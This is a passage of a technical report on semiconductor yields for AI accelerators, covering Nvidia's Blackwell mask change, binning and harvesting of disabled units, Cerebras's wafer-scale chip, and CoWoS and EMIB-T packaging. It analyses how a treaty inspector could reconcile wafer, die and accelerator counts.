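A well-known comparison of TSMC's yields in Arizona and Taiwan has the weakness that Gelsinger described. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's US division, told a webinar that the share of usable chips at the new Arizona plant was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) attributes this account to one participant. The Potomac Institute, which hosted the webinar, later quoted the news report as one of the event's main takeaways, which makes a misquotation less likely but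 is not independent evidence about yield.

Without the die size and the Taiwanese yield, it is hard to know how much defect density would have to fall to produce a four-percentage-point difference in yield. Raising the yield of the 814 mm² example die from 44.3 to 48.3 percent would require a fall of about 11 percent, while raising the yield of a 1 cm² die from 90.5 to 94.5 percent would require a fall of 43 percent.

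A four-point difference in yield on 10,000 wafers of the example die is about 25,000 dies, so an inspector who applied one fab's yield to another could make a large error. Several companies in Leachman's survey lost yield when they moved a process between fabs, because the machines, settings or solvents differed. According to Nenni, by April 2026 TSMC was describing yields at its overseas plants as comparable to those in Taiwan. Arizona's early lead may have disappeared, or TSMC may consider yields four points apart to be comparable.

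### The Blackwell mask change

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after Hopper (which includes the H100), had a yield problem large enough to appear in the company's accounts. The problem is therefore unusually well documented for an AI chip.

In early August 2024 the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more. Nvidia confirmed part of the story on 28 August in a commentary attached to its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the US financial regulator. Chief financial officer Colette Kress wrote that the company had changed the Blackwell mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, "to improve production yield". Nvidia had already shipped samples to customers, and it planned to start volume production in the quarter beginning in late October.

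Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts the same day that the chip had needed no functional changes (Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). In October he said that the chip had worked but a design flaw had made its yield low, and that the mistake was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Shibu, 2024, *'100% Nvidia's Fault'*).

These statements do not show at which stage of production the losses occurred. The mask change suggests that the dies were at fault, but analysts had also linked the problem to a version of CoWoS packaging that was new to high-volume production, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*. A weakness in the die might appear only after assembly, in which case it would lower packaging yield rather than die yield, even though the remedy was a new mask.

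Nvidia recorded $908 million in provisions in the quarter to July 2024, mainly because of "low-yielding Blackwell material", according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2024). A company records such a provision when it expects its stock, or parts it has promised to buy, to be worth less than they cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 3.3 percentage points from the previous quarter, which the company attributed mainly to these provisions and to a larger share of new products in its sales.

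| Quarter ending | Gross margin | Provisions | Net reduction in gross margin from provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 70.1% | $576 million | 3.6 points |
| October 2023 | 74.0% | $681 million | 2.4 points |
| April 2024 | 78.4% | about $400 million | about 1 point |
| July 2024 | 75.1% | $908 million | 2.7 points |
| October 2024 | 74.6% | $865 million | 2.2 points |

Nvidia's provisions reduced gross margin by more in the quarter to July 2023, well before Blackwell, than they did a year later. The $908 million therefore includes ordinary write-downs as well as the cost of the flaw, and Nvidia did not publish the split.

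In its next quarterly report, Nvidia (2024) described the mask change as successful and confirmed that yields had improved. Provisions barely fell, but Nvidia no longer attributed them to low yield. Nvidia (2025) then announced billions of dollars in Blackwell sales for the quarter to January 2025. Gross margin fell again that quarter, to 73.0 percent, which Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results* (2025) attributes mainly to a shift towards more complex and expensive systems. An outsider who treated falling margin as a sign of falling yield would have wrongly concluded that yields had worsened after the mask change.

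The provision is also hard to convert into a number of chips. If the whole $908 million was for finished wafers at an invented cost of $15,000 each, it would cover about 60,000 wafers, with some 3.8 million die sites. If it was for assembled packages at an invented $5,000 each, with two compute dies in each, it would cover about 180,000 packages and 360,000 dies. The number of dies differs about tenfold depending on the stage of production the material had reached, and neither figure excludes the part of the provision unrelated to Blackwell.

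Chips that a company has written down may still exist and be sold later. Nvidia reversed $85 million of earlier provisions in the July quarter, partly because it had sold stock it had previously written down. An inspector who removed written-down chips from the count would miss any that Nvidia later sold.

Mask changes are routine. The companies in Leachman's survey typically made many of them early in the life of a leading product, and a growing number were to raise yield. A smaller correction than Blackwell's could shift yield by several percentage points without showing up in the company's accounts. A new mask cannot help wafers that have already passed the step where the fab uses it, so for a time the line holds wafers with both the old and new patterns, and an inspector would need a separate yield for each.

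### Scrapped wafers and the evidence they leave

A design flaw lowers the yield of every wafer that carries it, but an accident can ruin whole wafers at once, such as when a worker or machine skips a step, repeats one or uses the wrong recipe. Companies also told Leachman that yield had suddenly collapsed after seemingly harmless changes to purified water, solvents or cleaning.

In January 2019, a contaminated batch of photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, ruined wafers at one of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. In January 2025, an earthquake forced the company to scrap wafers that were still in production. TSMC told investors the financial cost of each event, but converting that cost into a number of wafers requires guessing their value and how close they were to being finished. The company-wide cost also does not show which customers' products were affected.

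Such losses can be large enough to hide a serious diversion. With the hypothetical yields from the first section, 10,000 finished wafers would produce about 195,000 accelerators. If a fab scrapped 9,000 wafers but reported scrapping 10,000, it could make about 19,500 accelerators from the other 1,000.

Outsiders can confirm an earthquake from seismic records and a power cut from the electricity company, but neither source shows how many wafers were lost. An inspector with access to the fab could count the scrapped wafers if the manufacturer kept them. Wafers usually carry an identification mark that would let the inspector match each one to a wafer start. This makes the loss of whole wafers easier to check than the failure of individual dies.

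Contamination is harder to confirm than breakage, because a contaminated wafer may look sound and a half-finished one has no complete circuits to test. The inspector would have to rely on the fab's own inspection records, and the fabs in Leachman's survey inspected only a sample of wafers during production. The chemical supplier and other customers who received the same batch could provide independent evidence.

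The companies involved should have better evidence of a flaw like Blackwell's. The old and new masks differ physically, and wafer test maps or package test records from before and after the change should show a jump in yield. The public had only Nvidia's statements, the delay and the later sales. Nvidia had legal reasons to be careful in its quarterly reports, because it could face penalties and lawsuits for misleading investors. The public evidence is therefore enough to establish that Blackwell had a yield problem and that the new mask reduced it, but not to calculate the yield before or after the change.

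Some dies reported as defective were in working order. Companies in the survey described probes that made poor contact with the dies and errors in test software that recorded good dies as bad. The worst cases were easy to spot because whole rows of dies or entire wafers appeared to fail. Slight timing errors were harder to spot, and they caused some good dies to fail the test. A dishonest manufacturer could introduce such an error deliberately and keep the working dies that its records listed as scrap. To detect this, an inspector would have to retest a sample of the rejected dies on equipment that the manufacturer did not control.

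## What product specifications reveal about binning and harvesting

To leave room for harvesting, designers usually put more processing units on a large die than the finished product uses. In Nvidia's designs, this unit is the streaming multiprocessor (SM), which has its own arithmetic circuits and a small amount of memory. Nvidia (2022) lists 144 SMs on the complete GH100, the 814 mm² die inside the H100, but only 132 in the SXM5. The SXM5 is the most powerful version of the H100, and even it has a twelfth of the die's SMs switched off.

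Cerebras cites Intel's Core Duo, a two-core processor released in 2006, as an early example of the practice. If one core was faulty, Intel disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo.

### Units built and units enabled

| Product | Repeated unit | Built | Enabled | Share enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM5 | SM | 144 | 132 | 91.7% |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | SM | 144 | 114 | 79.2% |
| Nvidia H20 | SM | 144 | 78 | 54.2% |
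| Nvidia B200 | SM | 160 | 148 | 92.5% |
| AMD MI300X | Compute unit | 320 | 304 | 95.0% |
| AMD MI355X | Compute unit | 288 | 256 | 88.9% |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Core | 970,000 | 900,000 | 92.8% |

The PCIe version of the H100 is a card for ordinary servers, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The count for the H20 comes from third-party specification lists because Nvidia's 2022 description of the die predates the H20.

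The B200 is a Blackwell accelerator with two compute dies. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) lists 148 SMs for it, and Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement* breaks this down as 74 enabled out of 80 on each die. The two dies therefore have 160 SMs in total, which matches the number Nvidia gives for the full version of Blackwell Ultra, the B200's successor.

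AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in these chips, splits the processor into smaller dies. According to AMD, each compute die in the MI300 series has 40 compute units, two of them disabled "for yield management". The MI300X has eight of these dies. Its successor, the MI355X, also has eight, each with 32 of its 36 compute units active.

For some of the newest chips, makers have published only one of the two numbers. AMD lists 256 "active" processors for the MI455X of 2026 without saying how many it builds. Nvidia gives 224 SMs for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but does not say whether that is the full design or the shipped product. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, the block diagram shows eight clusters, some with 30 SMs and others with 26. These add up to 224 only if there are four of each. If Nvidia builds every cluster with 30, the full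 design has 240 SMs and the enabled share is 93 percent, close to the figures for the H100 and B200. But the smaller clusters may have been designed with only 26.

Manufacturers' documents can also be inconsistent. In a white paper on its professional graphics cards, Nvidia states that the RTX PRO 6000 uses the full GB202 die, which has 192 SMs, but it also lists 752 texture units for the card. At four texture units per SM, that implies 188 SMs.

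### How a faulty unit is switched off

At wafer test, a machine feeds known inputs into each block of the die and compares the outputs with the correct answers. It can then mark faulty blocks by programming fuses, tiny switches that a pulse of current changes permanently. Each time the chip starts up, its control circuits read the fuses and leave the marked blocks off. Software can detect only the remaining blocks, which are numbered as if the others did not exist. The manufacturer can program more fuses after packaging if a block fails a later test. Faults in on-chip memory often don't require disabling a block, because designers include spare rows and columns of memory cells to replace bad ones.

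A usable chip needs enough working units that the rest of the chip can reach. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* estimates yield by scattering simulated faults over a design with spare cores and routers, the circuits that pass data between cores. In its model, a failed router disables all its links, and a chip passes only if enough working cores remain connected to one another.

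Nvidia's layout imposes similar limits. The GH100's SMs come in pairs, with nine pairs in each of eight clusters. Both versions of the H100 have a whole number of pairs enabled, which suggests that when one SM is faulty, its partner is usually disabled too. If so, the SXM5 can tolerate defects in up to six pairs, a stricter limit than the one Cerebras describes, which allows defects in any 12 SMs. The SXM5 needs all eight clusters, while Nvidia lists "7 or 8" for the PCIe version. A die with one unusable cluster has at most 126 working SMs, so it can't be used as an SXM5 but can still become a PCIe card.

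The missing units may be in different places on different chips. Lockwood noticed in online notes on the H100 that its sixty-six pairs do not divide evenly among eight clusters. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, investigated the layout of the B200 by running small programs on it. They worked out which SMs shared a cluster, then measured how long each took to reach different parts of the chip's memory. The delays split the SMs into two groups, one for each die.

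Chen and Patel estimate that one die had 39 working pairs of SMs out of 40 and the other had 35. The dies therefore had 78 and 70 working SMs, a large difference that the average of 74 doesn't show. Chen and Patel describe part of this assignment as a guess. If it is right, Nvidia can match a weaker die with a stronger one, and whether a die with 70 SMs passes may depend on which other dies are available.

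### How harvesting raises die yield

The Poisson yield of 44.3 percent for the 814 mm² example die assumed that any defect ruins it. Now suppose that defects in a share t of the die's area do no harm, because the manufacturer can switch off or replace whatever they hit. Only defects in the remaining area are fatal, so the formula becomes

Y = e^(−(1 − t)·A·D0)

If t is 60 percent, the die has 0.326 fatal defects on average and yield rises to 72.2 percent. If t is 90 percent, yield rises to 92.2 percent. Yield rises in both cases without any improvement at the fab, since the wafers carry the same number of defects.

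This formula allows any number of defects in the tolerant area. A real product has a limited number of spares, but a few are enough when defects are randomly scattered at this density. The next table assumes that each defect in the tolerant area disables a different block.

| Faulty blocks allowed | Yield if 60% of the area is tolerant | Yield if 90% of the area is tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3% | 44.3% |
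| 1 | 65.9% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 72.2% | 92.2% |

The first spare block provides most of the yield gain, because most defective dies have only one defect. Beyond three spares, nearly all the remaining failures come from defects in circuits that have no backup.

Nvidia has not published what share of the H100's area can tolerate defects. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and wiring between units occupy "perhaps up to 50%" of a chip like the H100. If the SMs filled the other half and were the only part that could tolerate defects, yield would be 66.6 percent. That figure is probably too low, because the H100 also ships with only 50 of its 60 megabytes of main cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers enabled, so Nvidia can work around some faults outside the SMs.

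A teardown can narrow the range but not settle it. TechInsights sells a floorplan analysis of the H100. A floorplan can show how much area each type of block occupies, but not which circuits inside the blocks have spares. Yole Group also sells a teardown, *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Its contents list includes a chapter called "Yields Explanation & Hypotheses", so the analysts had to assume a yield even though they had the chip.

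Harvesting makes an inspector's yield estimate depend less on how defects cluster and more on how much of the die can tolerate them. Without harvesting, the Poisson and Seeds models differ by almost eleven percentage points for the example die. If 60 percent of the die's area is tolerant, they give yields of 72.2 and 75.4 percent. But the estimate rises by twenty points if the tolerant share is 90 percent instead of 60, which is about 126,000 more dies on 10,000 wafers with 63 die sites each.

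Cerebras warns that a dense cluster of defects could still overwhelm the spares and disable the whole chip, and that even fault-tolerant chips will not yield close to 100 percent in practice.

### Cerebras's wafer-sized chip

Cerebras relies on harvesting more than any other maker in the table, because its WSE-3 is a single square chip of 46,225 mm² that takes up most of a wafer. At 0.1 defects per cm², it would have 46 defects on average. If a single defect ruined the chip, only about one in 10^20 would be good under the Poisson model.

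Cerebras limits the damage from each defect by making its cores tiny. A WSE-3 core covers about 0.05 mm², compared with roughly 6 mm² for an H100's SM, so a defect disables about a hundredth as much silicon. Cerebras calculates that 46 defects would disable only 2.2 mm² of cores on the WSE-3, while the 59 defects expected on a wafer of H100-sized dies would disable 361 mm² of SMs. The wiring between cores has redundant paths, so data can travel around a defective core, and spare cores nearby take over its work.

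*Theseus* (2024), a study of how to design wafer-scale chips, notes that spare cores take up area that could have been used for computation, so a designer has to weigh a higher yield against a slower chip. The study also contrasts Cerebras's method with that of Dojo, Tesla's training computer, which combines dies that have already passed their tests. Cerebras cannot discard a bad part of the wafer, so it has to make that part usable or disable it.

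The WSE-3 has 70,000 cores switched off, about 1,500 times the number that 46 scattered defects, the total expected at the reported density of 0.1 per cm², would disable. Clustered faults or wiring problems may account for some of the others. But Cerebras sells every chip with the same 900,000 active cores, so the specification has to allow for wafers much worse than average, and Cerebras switches off working cores on the better ones to match it. Dividing the 70,000 disabled cores by the chip's area would therefore overstate the defect density, giving about 150 per cm².

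Reconciling counts is simpler for this design than for any other, because each wafer makes at most one chip. The inspector doesn't need to count die sites or divide by the number of dies in a package. A missing chip also means a missing wafer, which is harder to hide among the scrap.

### Several products from one die

Nvidia has sold the GH100 die in at least four forms, which differ in memory as well as in SMs.

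| Product | SMs enabled | Memory stacks in use |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 132 | 6 |
| H100 SXM5 | 132 | 5 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 5 |
| H20 | 78 | 6 |

These products differ in which defects they allow, so they cannot simply be ranked from best to worst. A die with 132 good SMs and a faulty connection to one memory stack could become an H100 but not an H20, while a die with 100 good SMs and six working connections could become an H20 but neither version of the H100.

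Die yield therefore depends on the product. Suppose that out of 1,000 dies, 700 meet the requirements of the SXM5 and another 80 meet only those of the PCIe version. Die yield is 70 percent for the SXM5 and 78 percent for the PCIe version, since any die good enough for the SXM5 also qualifies for the PCIe version. Both percentages count the same 700 dies, so they cannot be added. If customers want more PCIe cards, the maker can use 100 of the better dies for them and ship 600 SXM5s and 180 PCIe cards. An inspector who estimated yield from those shipments would get 60 percent for the SXM5 instead of 70.

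Some of the lower-tier products are not sold for AI. The A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, has 108 of the 128 SMs on its die enabled. In 2021 Nvidia put the same die in the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, with 70 SMs enabled and 8 gigabytes of memory, a fifth as much as the smallest A100. A count of data-centre accelerators would leave these cards out.

The same gap exists between professional and gaming cards. The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, both use the GB202 die. TechPowerUp reports that the RTX 5090 has 21,760 of the die's 24,576 arithmetic cores (170 of 192 SMs) and 96 of its 128 megabytes of cache enabled.

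Unit counts do not reveal every kind of binning. AMD sells two accelerators in the same series, the air-cooled MI350X, which draws 1,000 watts, and the liquid-cooled MI355X, which draws 1,400. It gives a single layout of up to 256 active units for the whole series, so if it sorts dies between the two models by power consumption, the unit counts will not show it.

### Working units that makers switch off

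A disabled unit may work perfectly. In 2009, owners of AMD's three-core Phenom II processors found they could enable a hidden fourth core by changing a motherboard setting, and on many chips that core worked. AMD had sold some good four-core dies as three-core processors, presumably because demand for the cheaper model exceeded the supply of faulty dies. Fuses make disabled units much harder to recover on modern accelerators, but the commercial reason for disabling good units is the same.

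Makers also switch off working units so that all chips of one model perform alike, or to save power. AMD says it left four units inactive on each MI355X compute die to achieve both high yield and efficient operating frequencies, while Chips and Cheese mentions only yield. The share of disabled units rose from 5 percent on the MI300X to 11 percent on the MI355X, which is made on a newer process. AMD may have given up units in order to run the rest faster, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the newer process had more defects.

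Random defects alone would supply very few dies for the lower-tier products. In the example where 90 percent of the die area can tolerate defects, only about one die in 100,000 would escape fatal damage and still have more than six faulty pairs of SMs. Clusters of defects, a dead group of SMs or high power consumption could account for many of the H100 PCIe cards that Nvidia sold. If they don't, Nvidia must have used dies that could have been SXM5s.

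The H20 is the clearest case of deliberate disabling. It has 59 percent as many SMs as the SXM5 but only about 15 percent of its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI. Each remaining SM therefore runs at about a quarter of its usual rate. Manufacturing defects would not slow 78 SMs by the same amount. Nvidia limited them to comply with US export rules.

The US export rules of October 2023 scored a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which restrictions began for a die of its size. The H100 SXM5 scores about 16,000.

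Specifications therefore cannot give the defect rate. If the fab had 0.5 defects per cm², five times as many as in the example, and 60 percent of the die's area could tolerate defects, only about 19 percent of dies would qualify as an SXM5, compared with 72 percent at the lower density. The specification would be 132 of 144 SMs in both cases. Testing the disabled blocks of finished chips for damage would not give the rate either, because dies with fatal defects never reach a customer.

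Published specifications set a minimum that every chip of a given model must meet, and an inspector can check it by running a program that counts the enabled units. If a maker recorded dies as H20s but left 132 SMs on, checking a random sample this way would probably expose it. Inspectors can also use specifications to learn which other products to look for, such as the Ascend accelerators that Huawei sells with some cores disabled.

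### Counting dies, accelerators or computing power

An inspector could express chip output in three ways, each affected by a different decision by the manufacturer. The table starts with 100,000 compute dies that passed the test for the product named, before any packaging losses. Computing power is in H100-equivalents, based on rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Product | Compute dies | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
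|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| H20 | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 15,000 |
| B200 | 100,000 | 50,000 | about 125,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 100,000 | 12,500 | about 31,000 |

Die counts are the easiest to compare with wafers, because each die comes from one site on a wafer and still counts as one die whatever product it goes into. But they are a poor measure of military or scientific value, since AMD's compute dies are much smaller than Nvidia's, and they don't distinguish an H100 from an H20. Accelerator counts are more useful for checking sales and installations, but the inspector has to know how many dies each package contains, which can vary even for a single die design. AMD's MI300 accelerators use either six or eight compute dies, so 24 dies could make four accelerators or three.

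Computing power is the count closest to what an AI treaty would want to limit, but it is also the easiest for a manufacturer to change without making or losing a die. If Nvidia used a fifth of its GH100 dies in H20s instead of H100s, total computing power would fall by 17 percent. An inspector who expected a fixed amount of computing power per wafer would see a large shortfall, even though no dies were missing.

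The result also depends on numerical precision. Nvidia rates Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra at the same speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 5 quadrillion operations per second, but Blackwell Ultra is 50 percent faster in Nvidia's 4-bit format. The H20's low score understates its value for running trained AI models, which often depends more on memory speed. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

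Chips just below a legal threshold for computing power may also be left out of the records altogether. The H20 was 32 points under the American limit, but in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export it to China anyway, so Nvidia had to write off unsold stock. The chips became restricted without any physical change. An inspector who had recorded only restricted chips would have had no earlier count of H20s to check against.

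The draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would correspond to about 108 H20s if the treaty measured equivalence by 8-bit speed. A die becomes one product or the other only when the manufacturer programs its fuses. To keep the wafer count and the treaty count consistent, an inspector would need to record every working die at wafer test, including those meant for unrestricted products, and then which product each one became.

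## What packaging and test data show

A complete record of the dies that passed wafer test would not be enough to predict how many accelerators a plant will finish, because some of those dies fail later and some scrapped dies would have worked.

### What a wafer probe can and cannot test

During wafer testing, thousands of fine needles on a plate called a probe card touch the die's metal contacts and supply power. Designers also build self-test circuits into the die to check its logic and memory and send out the results through a few contacts.

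The contacts that will join the die to its neighbours are hard to probe because they are small and close together. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) puts the spacing at 45 micrometres in one of Intel's current server processors and about 35 in a newer design. Manufacturers commonly probe a smaller set of larger pads and leave many of the fine contacts untouched. It is also hard to supply an accelerator die's full current through the probe needles and to remove the heat, so the die may never run at full load during probing. No probe can test the link between a compute die and its memory, because that link does not exist until assembly.

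Assembly can also damage a working die or leave it badly connected. Silicon expands less than the organic substrate beneath it, so a large package bends as it heats and cools. Lightmatter, a company that makes optical links between chips, measured about 59 micrometres of bending when it attached a silicon layer to a substrate at 260 °C. Ahmad and colleagues estimate the layer's area at 2,100 mm², less than half that of the largest CoWoS packages now in production. They say this much bending could spoil the joints. Lightmatter held the substrate flat with a magnetic fixture and reported an electrical assembly yield above 95 percent.

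Engineers have trouble finding such faults after packaging. The chip industry newsletter techsoda points out that nobody can physically probe individual dies once they are stacked in a package. So a weakness in a die may stay hidden until the package fails, as may have happened with Blackwell.

### Test escapes and over-rejection

A test escape is a faulty part that passes its test, so a known-good die is only a die with a low probability of being an escape. Over-rejection, or overkill, happens when a good part fails its test and the manufacturer throws it away.

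In 1981 T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown published a formula for the escape rate. Let Y be the true share of sound dies and T the share of killer defects that the test can detect. If defects land independently, a share Y^T of the dies have no detectable defect, so they pass. Only a share Y are actually sound. The faulty share of the passing dies is then

escape rate = 1 − Y^(1−T)

If 70 percent of dies are sound and the test detects 95 percent of killer defects (T = 95 percent), 1.8 percent of the passing dies are faulty. If only 44.3 percent are sound, as in the Poisson example for an 814 mm² die, 4.0 percent of the passing dies are faulty. Raising T to 99 percent cuts these rates to about 0.4 and 0.8 percent. T is hard to know because engineers usually calculate it for a list of simulated faults, and real defects may behave differently.

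The formula also means that a bad run of wafers lowers packaging yield as well as die yield, even if the packaging line works as before. An inspector who treated the two yields as unrelated would underestimate the uncertainty in the final count.

Manufacturers rarely publish escape rates, but operators of large data centres have measured some of the faults that all the factory tests missed. Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few processor cores per several thousand machines silently made wrong calculations. These were ordinary processors, and some of the faults may have developed with age. The escape rate from wafer test alone should be higher, because package test and final test catch many of the faulty dies that wafer test misses.

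Over-rejection is harder to measure because someone has to retest the scrap. Companies told Leachman that the causes include poor probe contacts and software errors. Manufacturers also set test limits stricter than the product needs, because packaging a bad die can waste the whole package, while rejecting a good one wastes only that die. In the first section's example, 399,000 dies passed wafer test. If the test had wrongly rejected 2 percent of all the good dies, the scrap would contain about 8,100 working ones, and an honest manufacturer could be unaware of them. After the later losses, they would be enough for about 3,800 accelerators.

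### How small risks compound

Suppose that an accelerator has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, a layout that Ahmad and colleagues compare to Blackwell's. Each compute die that reaches the packaging line has a 99 percent chance of being sound, each memory stack has a 99.5 percent chance, and assembly succeeds 98 percent of the time. These inputs are illustrative. If failures are independent, the share of packages that work is

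0.99² × 0.995⁸ × 0.98 ≈ 92.3 percent

About one package in thirteen fails, even though every input is at least 98 percent. The next table applies the same inputs to smaller and larger packages.

| Compute dies | HBM stacks | Packages that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 92.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 80.2% |

The last row matches a package that TSMC plans to produce in 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks. Bringing its yield back to 92 percent without better assembly would require 99.7 percent of the compute dies and 99.85 percent of the stacks to be sound. Larger packages will therefore need better testing of the parts as well as better assembly.

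Memory has a large effect on package yield because each package contains many stacks. In the two-die package, reducing the chance that each stack is good by half a percentage point, to 99 percent, lowers the yield to 88.6 percent. Reducing the chance that each compute die is good by a full point, to 98 percent, lowers the yield only to 90.4 percent.

The first section's example split these losses between a packaging yield of 95 percent and a final-test yield of 98 percent, which multiply to about 93 percent. One company may find a fault at package test that another finds only at final test, so the combined figures are better for comparing companies.

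### CoWoS and EMIB-T

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". Once the dies and memory are on the shared silicon layer, called an interposer, TSMC mounts the interposer on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board.

*Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) reports an interview with Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, about an early yield crisis with thin interposers for Xilinx, a designer of reprogrammable chips. The headline gives the yield as 0 percent. That figure is a recollection from years later, but it suggests that an established process can reveal little about the first months of a new one.

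By 2026 TSMC was producing CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles, which have room for about 4,700 mm² of silicon. A reticle here means the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm². TSMC's May yield figure of over 98 percent is for 5.5-reticle packages and came from vice president Yuan Li-pen, according to Chang and Chao's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that in August Jun He, the vice president responsible for packaging, said yields were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' AI products and reached 99 percent in some cases. These products were already in high-volume manufacturing, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC finally catching up to AI packaging demand*.

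None of these reports defines the yield. If 98 percent is the share of all assembled packages that work, the parts must be much better than in the example above. Even with perfect memory and assembly, about 99 percent of the compute dies in those packages would have to work. But TSMC may exclude packages that fail because of a faulty die or memory stack from the figure. In that case, 98 percent is only the last factor in the calculation, and the overall yield could still be 92 percent. The second reading seems more likely, because the memory comes from other companies and TSMC has little reason to count their faults against its own process. For the 199,500 packages in the first section's example, the two readings differ by about 11,400 accelerators.

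Intel's competing technology, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of a full interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections that carry power through the bridges. TrendForce's *Intel's EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026) cites the technology site Wccftech for a yield of about 90 percent. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, citing industry checks, called this a "technology validation yield" for a process still in development and warned that it was different from a final production yield (*Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*). Comparing 90 percent with 98 percent therefore means comparing a development result with the output of a mature production line.

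Intel's own statements are less specific. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan told investors in July that EMIB-T's yield and reliability were "hitting targets", according to Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026). An earlier product brief from Intel (2025) said that assembly yields for EMIB designs already in mass production matched those of ordinary packages of equal complexity. Kuo puts the industry's yield for ordinary packages at generally above 98 percent. The brief's comparison does not cover EMIB-T, which had not reached mass production. In August the chip designer MediaTek described EMIB's yield as very good, also without giving a number, according to Liu (2026), *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp*. The headline of Hess (2026), *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction*, still put EMIB-T's yield at 90 percent that month.

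Kuo expects raising yield from 90 to 98 percent to be harder than reaching 90 percent. The failure rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 2 percent, and a large package has many places to fail. Intel's 120 mm package uses 20 bridges, according to the Korean news report *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (Kwon, 2026). If bridges were the only source of failure and each worked 99.5 percent of the time, 90.5 percent of packages would work. To reach 98 percent, each bridge would have to work 99.9 percent of the time.

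The substrate has its own yield. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reports that Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, was working towards an initial yield of about 50 percent for EMIB, while package yields were approaching 90 percent. At those yields, about 45 percent of substrates would end up in working packages. A manufacturer can reject a bad substrate before mounting anything on it, so this would be the wrong figure for counting compute dies. Kwon reports that Intel said in December that substrate yield was above an undisclosed year-end target and that production of the first batches had begun.

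Engineers can use "yield" to mean very different things. Ahmad and colleagues describe a test by Applied Materials and EV Group in which the yield was 98 percent for chains of 20 million tiny connections between two bonded wafers. In another test, Intel measured about 60 percent in two of three samples and called this a lower bound because of limitations in the test samples and the probing.

Six days after He's statement, Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) listed "yield risk" and "high scrap costs" among the drawbacks of CoWoS, but gave no yield figure. An EE Times article, summarised in Design And Reuse's *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*, had a stronger warning in its headline.

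Counterpoint's warning and TSMC's figure can both be right, because scrap costs depend on the value of each failed package as well as the number of failures. Packaging alone can cost nearly $1,000 for an Nvidia Rubin-generation processor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Chip Packaging Constraints Create an Opening for Intel's EMIB Technology* (2026), and the dies and memory add to that. Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 130 million accelerators with advanced packaging over five years. Making that many would produce about 2.7 million failed packages at a 98 percent yield, or about 1.3 million at 99 percent.

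### Memory stacks

An HBM stack is itself a package. The memory maker places eight, twelve or sixteen memory dies on a base die and connects them with vertical wires, so losses compound with height. If, for illustration, adding each layer succeeded 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 85 percent of sixteen-layer stacks and 79 percent of 24-layer stacks, a height Samsung is considering for future generations.

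Memory makers disclose little about their yields. In May 2024 Kwon Jae-soon, a manager at SK Hynix, told the Financial Times that the company had nearly reached its target yield of 80 percent for HBM3E, the generation then entering production. The figure is more than two years old, and HBM4 has since followed HBM3E, so it is a weak guide to current output.

The 80 percent also should not replace the 99.5 percent in the package calculation, because SK Hynix tests its stacks and sends the packaging plant only those that pass. An inspector needs the stack yield to convert memory wafers into stacks, and the share of delivered stacks that are defective despite passing to convert stacks into accelerators.

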